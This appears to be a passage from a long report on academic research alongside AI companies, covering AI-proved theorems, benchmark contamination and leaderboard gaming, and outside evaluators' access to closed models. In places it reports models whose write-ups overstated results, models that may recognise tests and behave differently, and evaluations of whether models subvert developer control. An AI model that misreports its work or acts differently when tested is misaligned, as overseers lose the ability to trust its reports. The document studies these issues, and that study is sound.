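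Academics quickly came to treat the use of AI as normal. Aaronson's post of 25 November, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, discusses a result by Yupan Liu on quantum interactive proofs, in which a weak computer checks a claim by exchanging messages with a powerful one. Liu used AI to prove that two messages are as powerful as three or more. Aaronson wrote that in 2025 this would have been one of the year's top results in the field, and the use of AI would have seemed "strange and wonderful". Now the use of AI "didn't even raise an eyebrow", and he had to remind himself that the result had happened at all.

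A theorist who refuses to use the models competes against academics who use them as well as against the companies. In *Speeding Up the Process of Mourning*, Omer Reingold (2026) accepts that mathematicians may push back against the companies, but he calls it "bargaining" to hope that their work can stay much the same if the companies stop proving theorems. He wants senior academics to respond quickly because they have secure jobs and their students do not.

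In *TCS, AI, and the Adults in the Room*, Clément Canonne (2026) asks what society pays theorists for. His possible answers include creating knowledge for its own sake, spreading it, and teaching students to think about the world computationally. The case for using the models depends heavily on which purpose matters. Refusing a tool that proves theorems makes little sense if the purpose is to find out what is true. But if it is to train people, a supervisor may want a student to struggle with some proofs alone, since someone who has never worked out a proof may be a poor judge of one.

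Theorists also have many proofs to explain. When OpenAI released its 372 results, apparently nobody understood more than a few of the proofs. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper so badly written that she needed AI help to read it, and she asked Astra to gather claims scattered across its pages. Khanna and his co-authors did similar explanatory work when they simplified their proof. This work is useful, but journals and hiring committees have usually given most of the credit to whoever proves a theorem first.

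### Where agents still do badly

Mathematics suits AI models partly because a proof can be quick to check. Many of the new proofs are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. Most research has no such check. Suppose a student's agent produces 20 results and five are right. Finding those five takes 20 minutes if a computer can test each result in a minute, but 40 weeks if the student needs two weeks to check each one by hand.

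In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested open-ended research by asking two models to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Even with thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated their results, so a professor who read only the write-ups would have been misled.

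The test is hard to repeat with newer models. Epoch AI tried two that already knew of the human method, and they did better but didn't fully solve the task. The improvement may have come partly from greater ability and partly from knowing the answer. Kirgis and colleagues avoided this problem in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) by using two research questions whose answers were unpublished. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers behind the questions rejected both results. Two questions are a very small sample, and researchers who have already answered a question may be reluctant to accept a different answer. Still, the agents could do the engineering that university groups most often lack people for, though not the rest of the research, which academics are trained to do.

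Rybin's later experiments with a stronger model include a similar failure. He asked Astra to reduce a measure of error in a small image classifier as far as it could. The resulting network classified every training image correctly but only 70% of new ones, compared with 85% for an ordinary baseline. Rybin had deliberately framed the task as mathematical optimisation, so the agent pursued the target he gave it. A researcher who wanted a good classifier would have needed to notice that the target was wrong.

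### Which models scientists use

Most scientists who use AI models in published work do not use the newest ones. In *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined 522,248 papers that cited any of 1,629 foundation models. They used a language model to classify each citation from the surrounding text as use, adaptation or mere mention of the model, and corrected for the classifier's mistakes. About 1.5% of scientific publications in 2024 used or adapted such a model. Since 2019, 78% of the models that scientists adopted had open weights.

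Those models were usually old and small. In every field, the typical model was at least three years old when the paper came out. In 2015 the average model scientists adopted was 5.4 times larger than the average new model, but by 2024 the average new model was 6.9 times larger. Papers that used a model ten times larger appeared in journals with a slightly higher impact factor (by 0.9 points) and received about 1.2 times as many citations, after adjustment for year and field.

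Trišović and colleagues call this only suggestive evidence that small models hold scientists back. Richer groups may both use larger models and get more citations for other reasons. Vision models made up 62% of the use they counted, and a biologist outlining cells in a photograph may gain nothing from a model that can write essays. The method also misses any model a scientist used without citing, such as a chatbot that helped write the code.

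The trend is more worrying than the average because scientists were moving towards models that they could change less easily and that only the supplier could keep running. Between 2020 and 2023, use of closed models more than quintupled each year, from a low base, while use of open ones grew by 24% a year. Scientists adapted open models in 40% of cases and closed ones in 18%.

### The dispute over a CRISPR-like enzyme

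Scientists who use a closed model may send their unpublished ideas to a company that does research in the same field. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. The new system's function was still unknown in early October.

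Researchers at the University of Copenhagen had been working on something similar and had shared their unpublished work with Claude. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research there, told CNN in October that Anthropic's discovery was "essentially the same finding". He did not accuse the company of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic's account suggested.

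Anthropic had told The New York Times in September that it did not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not see them. If both statements are true, the Copenhagen work could not have reached the agents by either route. Two groups looking for unusual enzymes may also find the same one independently, as often happens in science. But the company holds the records that would settle the matter, and the Copenhagen researchers cannot inspect them. Even an honest company can leave customers unable to check what happened to their work if it sells them research tools and also competes with them.

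### Price, contracts and withdrawal

Price matters most when a project needs many agents. If all 950 of Anthropic's agents ran throughout, the search used:

950 agents × 21 hours = 19,950 agent-hours

At an assumed price of $10 per agent-hour, this would cost an outside group about $200,000. A $50,000 grant would pay for a quarter of it. One of Rybin's half-hour runs would cost $5. A small group can therefore afford to attack one well-defined problem much more easily than to search a whole database.

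The companies also have stronger models than the ones they sell, so an academic who uses a company's public model to compete with its staff starts at a disadvantage. Aaronson wrote in late November that he was virtually certain the laboratories were holding back major results relevant to cryptography. There may be good security reasons for this, but an outsider choosing a project in that area can't know whether somebody has already finished it.

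Contracts restrict what academics may do with a model's output. OpenAI and Anthropic have both forbidden customers to use it to develop competing models. This restriction matters little to a historian, but a computer scientist may come close to breaking such a rule by training a small model on a large one's answers, as the *s1* team did with a Google model. Access can also depend on where a researcher lives. OpenAI began blocking use of its API from China in July 2024.

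A supplier can also withdraw a model that published work depends on. In March 2023, OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would shut off Codex, a programming model that many papers had used. After researchers protested, it kept access open for them. A supplier can change a model without withdrawing it. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from other numbers fell from 84% to 51% between its March and June 2023 versions. A scientist who repeated an experiment that summer could have got a different answer without changing the method.

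### Precautions and what they give up

Running an open-weight model on the university's own computers deals with most of these risks. The data stay on the premises, the weights never change, and the company can't take back a model that the group has downloaded. The main technical limit is memory:

memory needed for the weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A model with 32 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, needs 64 gigabytes of memory, which fits on one 80-gigabyte chip. A model with a trillion parameters would need 2,000 gigabytes. Rounding each weight to half a byte reduces this to 500 gigabytes, which fits on eight such chips, but usually loses some accuracy. Many academic groups could barely spare eight chips, and they would also need someone to maintain the machine.

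A group that uses open-weight models also gives up some capability, since the best ones are some months behind the best closed models. This may not matter for sorting interviews or labelling images, but it matters much more to a theorist trying to prove a famous conjecture before anyone else. Fully open models let a researcher check whether the answer was in the training data, but they are usually weaker still.

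If only a closed model is good enough, a university can negotiate a contract that bars the company from storing researchers' requests or training on them. This protects patient records and unpublished ideas better than a personal subscription, but the university still has to trust the company to keep its promise. In case the company withdraws the model, researchers can record the exact version, save every request and answer, and repeat the main steps on another company's model. Repeating the steps costs more, and the second model may not be able to do the task.

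Researchers can also describe only part of a problem to the model and keep the central idea to themselves, though they will often get worse help. Or they can make a dated record before sharing anything with the model. Posting a preprint does this but shows every competitor what to work on. A cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from a file, can later show that the file existed on a certain date without revealing its contents. Such a record could show that a group had an idea before a company announced it, but not whether the company got the idea from them.

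## How can academics keep benchmarks independent?

Scientists who choose a company's model for their work usually look at its benchmark scores, as do the investors, journalists and reviewers who decide which AI research matters. Benchmarks therefore shape what all of them count as success. If a field measures progress by the share of programming problems that a model solves, a paper that raises the share by two points gets attention, while one that explains why models write insecure code looks like a side issue. Benchmarks also favour those who can afford to optimise for them. A company can train dozens of versions of a model and publish the best score, but a university group may have money for only one.

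Few AI benchmarks have the protections that CASP gave protein researchers.

### Who makes the tests, and who pays for them

Companies now announce most of their results in blog posts and press releases, where they choose which benchmarks to highlight. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examined the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025, and found 231 benchmarks in them. Company staff made up 43.9% of the benchmarks' authors, and academics 39.0%. For benchmarks that were new in 2025 and that Western developers highlighted, company staff made up 64.5% and academics 27.9%. The developers had helped create 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' scores. OpenAI alone highlighted ten of its own.

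Academics still write most of the benchmarks that appear at conferences. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About half had only academic authors, and 33 had only company authors. The samples cover different years, but together they suggest that companies have more influence over which tests become famous than over which tests get created.

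Authors' affiliations don't show who paid for the work. Epoch AI, a non-profit that runs several well-known benchmarks, is funded mainly by donations. Its largest listed gift is $22.7 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026. But Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists work with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, whose models it tests. Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard that began at Berkeley, became a company in 2025, with $100 million from investors.

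### How a high score can mislead

The simplest problem is that a model may have already seen the answers. In 2023, Princeton researchers published SWE-bench, which gives a model a real bug report from open-source software and runs tests on its repair. OpenAI had engineers review the problems and in 2024 released a selection of 500, called SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of programming ability until OpenAI abandoned it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the bugs and their repairs had long been public, and that every frontier model it tested could recall some of them. Given only a problem's identification number, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the repair, including the line numbers.

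Many of the problems were also faulty. OpenAI examined 138 that its o3 model often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4%. One required a specific function name that wasn't in the problem description. These flaws affect about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model without inside knowledge could hardly score above 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%. OpenAI retired the academic benchmark and recommended one from another company, Scale AI, to replace it.

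Faulty questions are common in other benchmarks too. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It reported major flaws in 25.7% of them, from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety and alignment. Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores on SWE-bench Verified by 9.9% and changed the order of the models. The agent both misses flaws and reports false ones, so the overall rate is rough, but the problem is clearly widespread. When Wang and colleagues compared its findings with corrections that one benchmark's maintainers had made independently, it had missed between a fifth and a third of the flaws, and some of its findings matched nothing on the maintainers' list.

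Even a sound test can mislead if companies report it selectively. In the announcements that Baack and colleagues studied, 63.2% of the benchmarks appeared in only one developer's announcements, so readers could not use them to compare models from different developers. Developers can also choose how to run a test. Reiter (2025) describes how Alejandro Cuadron ran SWE-bench Verified on OpenAI's o1 and got a much lower score than the company had reported. OpenAI had used a different set-up, which Reiter grants it might be able to justify, but the two scores did not belong in the same ranking.

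A test may also lack construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure the ability it is supposed to measure. The AIME, an American school mathematics contest, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's score on it is therefore a poor guide to how well the model does arithmetic with large numbers. They also found that only 16% of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models.

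Announcements can even describe the same test as measuring different things. LiveCodeBench is a programming test, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as one. Others labelled it a test of reasoning or, in xAI's case, "cost-efficient intelligence".

### The Leaderboard Illusion

Some companies also get better access to a test than their rivals do. The best-documented dispute about this concerns Chatbot Arena. Visitors to the site type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The operators turn the votes into scores, using a formula similar to the one for ranking chess players:

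chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

On Chatbot Arena, a model with a 17-point lead should win about 52% of its contests, and one with a 100-point lead about 64%. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, wrote that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by these scores.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) drew on data from two million contests between 243 models from 42 developers, held between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that some companies tested several unreleased versions of a model under false names and published only the best result. Meta had 27 such versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had ten. The team found no such versions from academic laboratories.

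Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if the versions are equally good. Each score combines the model's true ability with some luck, and the highest score usually belongs to a lucky version. If the random error has a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of ten equal versions will score about 15 points above its true level on average.

| Equal versions tested | Average inflation, error of 10 points | Average inflation, error of 5 points |
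|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 15 | 8 |
| 27 | 20 | 10 |
| 50 | 22 | 11 |

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard. They submitted the same model twice under different names, and the two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the gap between the two identical models was only noise, because their margins of error overlapped. That is true, and the margins imply an error of roughly 10 points for each score. But a company exploits this noise when it keeps the best of several results.

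The operators argue more convincingly that votes keep arriving after a model's release, so the effect of luck gradually disappears. They estimate the inflation at about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes, which matches the table's figure for an error of 5 points. Singh and colleagues reported much larger gains from simulations, about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 for twenty in another. The operators were right that these figures depended on how widely the researchers had assumed the versions would vary. Luck alone probably inflates scores only modestly, but the effect is greatest at launch, when newspapers report the ranking.

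Companies can gain more by finding the version that voters like best. LMArena considers this a benefit because it helps developers choose good models, but customers may not get the version that voters liked. In April 2025 Meta took second place on LMArena with an unreleased version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation. When the released version was ranked later, it came 32nd. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the Llama 4 results had been "fudged a little bit".

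The two sides also disagreed about data. Developers can learn from the requests their models receive, and Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%. In an experiment with a fixed amount of training, they raised the share of Arena data from 0% to 70%, and the model's win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that this test used 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so it proved little about a live ranking by people. It also said the paper understated the share of open models, which LMArena put at 40.9%. The paper's figures for open-weight and fully open models add up to 38.6%, so the dispute was over which models to call open.

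Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which enters its own models, and LMArena said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere that year. It added that any developer could test as many versions as LMArena's system could handle, under a policy public since March 2024. In response, LMArena promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, it would label the released model's score provisional until that model had 2,000 fresh votes. It did not accept the researchers' main demand that it publish every score and let nobody withdraw one.

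### OpenAI and FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a collection of original and very hard mathematics problems. The best model at the time solved about 2%. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 25.2%. The same day, Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. In January 2025, a contractor wrote in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that four earlier versions of Epoch AI's paper had not mentioned the funding. The Decoder noted that many of the more than 60 mathematicians who contributed had reportedly not known about it.

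Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and could see the problems and their solutions. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement publicly, and got it only shortly before the o3 announcement. But the contract allowed Epoch AI to tell contributors that an AI company was paying. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director and the lead author of the study of the compute divide, apologised. He wrote in the LessWrong discussion that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

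Besiroglu also mentioned a separate set of problems that OpenAI had not seen. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, bruce, pointed to a statement by Epoch AI's lead mathematician that this set did not exist yet. Epoch AI later wrote that it was still finalising 50 problems, and that OpenAI would see the questions but not the solutions.

There is no evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. It could have gained an advantage without doing so, since a company with the answers can compare several versions of a model and keep the best, as companies can on Chatbot Arena. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it. This doesn't prove misconduct either, because the released model differed from the December one, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* adds that OpenAI might have used more computing power, a stronger set-up or a different selection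 of problems. An independent test in December would have removed the need to guess.

Epoch AI has since promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly. Its results page carries a permanent notice of OpenAI's funding and exclusive access to part of FrontierMath. But the relationship continues, and in 2026 OpenAI paid for work that included an audit of the benchmark's data.

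In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 of the problems and removed 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. These 147 problems made up 42% of the benchmark. The errors had remained for a year and a half, partly because so few people were allowed to see the problems.

### What the remedies cost

Keeping the answers secret is the usual defence against training on the test. Minhui Zhu and colleagues, physicists led from Argonne National Laboratory and the University of Illinois, did this with CritPt (2025), a set of 71 research-style physics problems. They published the questions but withheld nearly all the answers. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, runs the grading service, which someone has to maintain for as long as people use the test. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes, as FrontierMath showed. Testing a closed model reveals even secret questions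 to its developer, because the organisers have to send them to the developer's computers. The organisers also need the developer's permission to run the test at all.

New questions avoid most of this. MathArena, which Mislav Balunović and colleagues at ETH Zurich launched in 2025, tests models on problems from mathematics contests soon after the contests take place. The team found strong signs that models had been trained on problems from the 2024 AIME. Running 50 models four times on 30 new problems produces 6,000 answers, which would cost $1,200 at an assumed 20 cents each. A university group can afford that, but it has to pay again for every contest, and scores from different years are hard to compare because one contest may be easier than another.

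Epoch AI has tried a more radical approach with a collection of unsolved problems, described in *About FrontierMath*. A computer can check proposed solutions, and because the problems are unsolved, there is no answer key to leak. However, a model's failure on one of them reveals little, since people have failed to solve it too.

Blind assessment, as in CASP, gives the most convincing results but requires the most work from experts. In February 2026 Mohammed Abouzaid and ten other mathematicians posted *First Proof*, ten questions from their own research whose answers they had not published and kept encrypted for about a week. OpenAI first thought six of its model's answers were probably right, then conceded that one of them was probably wrong. Outside experts had to read long proofs to check such answers, and nobody could verify how much human help the entrants had given their models. The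 questions could not be reused once the answers were public.

Disclosing funding is easy unless the sponsor insists on secrecy. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), a study of how to test models on problems too hard for most people, states that three of its authors work for Microsoft and that another has received money, directly or indirectly, from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It evaluates models from all four companies. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reports that the producer of a benchmark it analyses paid for the work, and that its author has since accepted a job offer from Google DeepMind. Readers who know about such interests can allow for them, but they still can't tell whether the interests changed the results.

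Checking whether a test measures its target mostly requires experts' time. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) develops one method, which is to compare scores across tests. If several tests measure mathematical reasoning, models' scores on them should agree more closely with one another than with scores on tests of other abilities. Another method is to examine the tasks and grading directly. Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues at the University of Illinois wrote a checklist for this in 2025 and applied it to their own CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into websites. Correcting the faults they found reduced the overestimate of the agents' performance by 33%. Expert judgement has limits here too. Bean and colleagues needed 29 reviewers, and when two of them rated the same paper, they agreed only moderately often.

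Fresh questions and full disclosure are usually the best use of a small group's money. Neither will help if the questions measure the wrong thing, so the group has to do some validity checks first.

### Scrutiny or free targets?

A sceptic could say that academics who build benchmarks are working for the companies without pay. They write the questions, volunteers supply the votes, and developers use the results to improve and advertise their products. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) calls benchmarks an important marketing tool. Once a test is public, its creators have little say in how companies use it. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published evidence contradicted the answers to about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a popular test of expert knowledge. Baack and colleagues found that more than 60% of that year's announcements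 citing the test appeared after FutureHouse's report. They also found that none of the 231 benchmarks in the announcements they studied dealt with bias, harm or safety, which companies usually leave to more technical documents.

A benchmark can be worth publishing even if companies will train their models to do well on it. If linguists publish a good test of translation into Romansh and companies train for it, Romansh speakers get better translations. Training for a test does harm when a company can raise the score without improving the ability, or when the test is meant to catch bad behaviour. A model trained to pass a published test for deception may just learn to recognise the test. Before building a benchmark, academics can therefore ask whether they would be pleased if a company trained for it. They should make it public and hard to cheat if they would be, and otherwise keep it hidden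 and accept the drawbacks of secrecy.

Academics should also ask whether the field needs another benchmark. *Harder Than the Task* (2026) counts 166 benchmarks that at least two of five leading laboratories report results on. New benchmarks can quickly become too easy. Language models took about three years to pass 90% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems from 2021, but newer and harder sets may be nearly solved on the day they appear. A major conference takes five or six months to publish a paper, so a student's benchmark could be obsolete before anyone cites it.

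*Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (2025) reports that recent benchmarks attract more citations and attention, which gives academics a reason to build new ones. Finding errors in a well-known benchmark brings less credit but may do more for public scrutiny, especially in safety, where Wang and colleagues found the highest rate of flaws. Their auditing tool is free, and using it requires expertise more than computing power.

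## How can outsiders study a company's closed models?

Anyone with an account can run a benchmark on a closed model. The score doesn't show why the model gave its answers, and it applies only to the version the company sells. Researchers need the company's cooperation to learn what happened during training or how its unreleased models behave.

### Levels of access

| Access | What outsiders can study | What they can't study |
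|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paid use | Errors, bias and memorised text in the public model's answers | Why the model gives those answers, or how it behaves without the company's filters |
| Researcher and tester programmes | The same things on a larger scale and, for selected testers, early versions or models with fewer safeguards | Training and, usually, the model's internal workings |
| The weights | The mechanisms behind a behaviour, and the effect of further training | How the company trained the model and uses it |
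| Internal systems, records and staff | Training runs, unreleased models, monitoring, and whether the company keeps its own rules | Anything the agreement leaves out |

Rare behaviour is especially hard to find through ordinary use. If a model does something harmful with probability *p* on each task, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* tasks is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model shows a behaviour once in 10,000 tasks, a researcher must run about 30,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing it. At an assumed $1 per task, that costs $30,000, and the researcher would learn little about the cause from a single sighting. The company may already have an example in its records.

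In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether models deceive their developers, gives other reasons for testers to work inside the company. Some of the worst failures may happen within the company long before it releases a model. Many also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo does this kind of work, so it gains if companies accept the argument, but a tester who sees only the finished model can't check the company's monitoring.

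Researchers who have a model's weights can study it without anyone's permission. METR, a non-profit that assesses the risks of AI models, assessed OpenAI's and Anthropic's closed models in partnership with the companies, but assessed DeepSeek's and Alibaba's open-weight models without any company involvement, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

A company could allow some of this research without handing over the weights. The National Deep Inference Fabric, led from Northeastern University, lets researchers send experiments to a shared computer and get back measurements of a large open-weight model's internal activity. A company could run a similar service for a closed model, but it would have to limit what the service returned, because outputs can reveal a model's weights. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used OpenAI's ordinary API to recover the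 final layer of two of its older models for less than $20. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to prevent this.

### Terms, suspensions and vanishing models

Companies' terms of service commonly forbid users to reverse-engineer a model or get around its safeguards. These rules are meant for criminals and competitors, but they also apply to a professor testing whether the safeguards work. In January 2024 the illustrator Reid Southen and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reported that Midjourney's image generator could produce scenes very similar to those in well-known films. Midjourney banned Southen during the tests. Later that year OpenAI sent warnings to people who had asked its o1 model about its hidden reasoning, including a manager of AI bug bounties at Mozilla. Few such cases are public, and nobody can count the studies that researchers gave up for fear of losing an account.

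Repeating a study can be harder than doing it the first time. A company may withdraw a model, as happened with Codex, or change the filters or hidden instructions around it while keeping the same name. If a second group then gets a different answer, it can't tell whether the first group made a mistake or the product changed. Saved answers let others check the analysis, but don't let them ask the old model new questions. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This makes later replication possible in principle, but Anthropic didn't promise to let outsiders run them.

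Researchers who get early access usually give up some freedom to publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from its contracts with outside testers, who had to sign confidentiality agreements and get written approval before publishing. The contracts treated everything an unreleased model produced as confidential. OpenAI said it reviewed papers for confidentiality and accuracy. Such a review can catch errors, but it also lets the company dispute a conclusion before anyone else reads it.

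### Safe harbour and flaw reports

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections for people who test public models in good faith, including by red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who followed accepted rules for disclosing what they found. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also stop suspending their accounts. The company could let a trusted body, such as a university, approve researchers in advance, or offer suspended researchers an independent appeal.

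The legal promise would give little protection to criminals who call themselves researchers, because it covers only people who follow the rules. The technical promise is riskier because a company has to decide about an account before it knows what the user will do. Approving researchers in advance reduces this risk, but it favours people at well-known institutions over independent testers such as Southen.

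A related group, also led by Longpre, dealt with what happens after a researcher finds something. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) observes that software security has standard reports, rewards and coordinating bodies, while AI has little of this. The group wanted three changes:

- a standard report that names the model version and explains how to reproduce the flaw;
- disclosure programmes at every large developer, with legal protection for researchers;
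- a centre that passes each report to everyone the flaw may affect.

The centre matters because a flaw in one company's model often appears in its rivals' models too, and a researcher who tells only the first company leaves the others exposed. But a collection of unfixed flaws would be valuable to attackers, so the centre would need tight security and agreed delays before publication.

Companies have adopted parts of these proposals. After seeing a draft of the 2024 paper, OpenAI extended its legal protection to academic research on model safety, though the scope remained unclear. Anthropic began paying invited testers in 2024 to find serious failures in its safeguards. Google launched a reward programme for AI flaws in October 2025, but excluded most cases where a model merely produces harmful content. Researchers who find security holes are therefore much better protected than those who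 find that a model treats some patients worse than others.

### Evaluators inside the companies

METR had little power in its first tests of GPT-4 and Claude, published in 2023. *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role* explains that the tests shouldn't count as audits and that METR did them under confidentiality agreements, with no right to disclose the findings. By early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all let METR examine their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

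In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first such team, from METR. Its six members have company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) gives customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture as examples. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

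OpenAI followed in November with narrower agreements, which it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four assessors are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a non-profit research laboratory) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of models). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe their conditions.

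| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Scope | Models, safety practices and incidents, with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI's own alignment tests; OpenAI decides on requests for more access |
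| What the company may redact | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for the conclusions | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publishing | No veto | Findings from staff interviews need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's promise to match Anthropic. Transluce agrees about the terms, writing that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It will examine at least one internal model but can't publish what it finds there. The full report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee can act on the findings, but outside researchers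 can't check them.

METR's part of the OpenAI programme goes well beyond what an ordinary customer could do. Under the plan, which Mowshowitz quotes, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR had recently helped OpenAI stress-test its monitoring, and the two have tentatively agreed on another assessment.

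Inside access has already led METR to disagree publicly with a company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted Anthropic's view that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But after reading a private version of the company's report, METR thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

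### When the evidence stays secret

A second METR assessment shows how much readers may have to take on trust. Between August and October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

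Anthropic could redact any non-public information here, more than it could under the terms it announced for the embedded team. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In the four-company study earlier in the year, METR said that redactions had hardly affected what it could show. The reason for the difference may be that evidence about how, and how fast, a company improves its models is much more useful to competitors than evidence that a model misbehaves.

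Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. This is a commercial reason, but also a safety reason for anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast. Both reasons justify the same redactions, so readers can't tell which one decided a doubtful case. When a committee of the British House of Commons asked for the redacted material, Anthropic declined. In its reply of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), the company conceded that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

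Security justifies some limits on what a company shares with outsiders better than others. A company could not recover stolen weights, and details of a weakness in a safeguard could help an attacker until the company fixes it. These risks don't justify withholding the number of times a monitor failed or the share of training runs it covered.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes a deeper argument for publishing the evidence. An accountant can verify a company's books because accounting has settled rules. Nobody has settled how to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, so an evaluator's private verdict rests largely on judgement. Other researchers need the evidence to improve the methods as well as to check the verdict. For example, METR's analysis of one benchmark index put Anthropic's recent rate of progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but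 reasonable changes to the method gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. More people working on the same data might narrow that range.

### What university researchers can get

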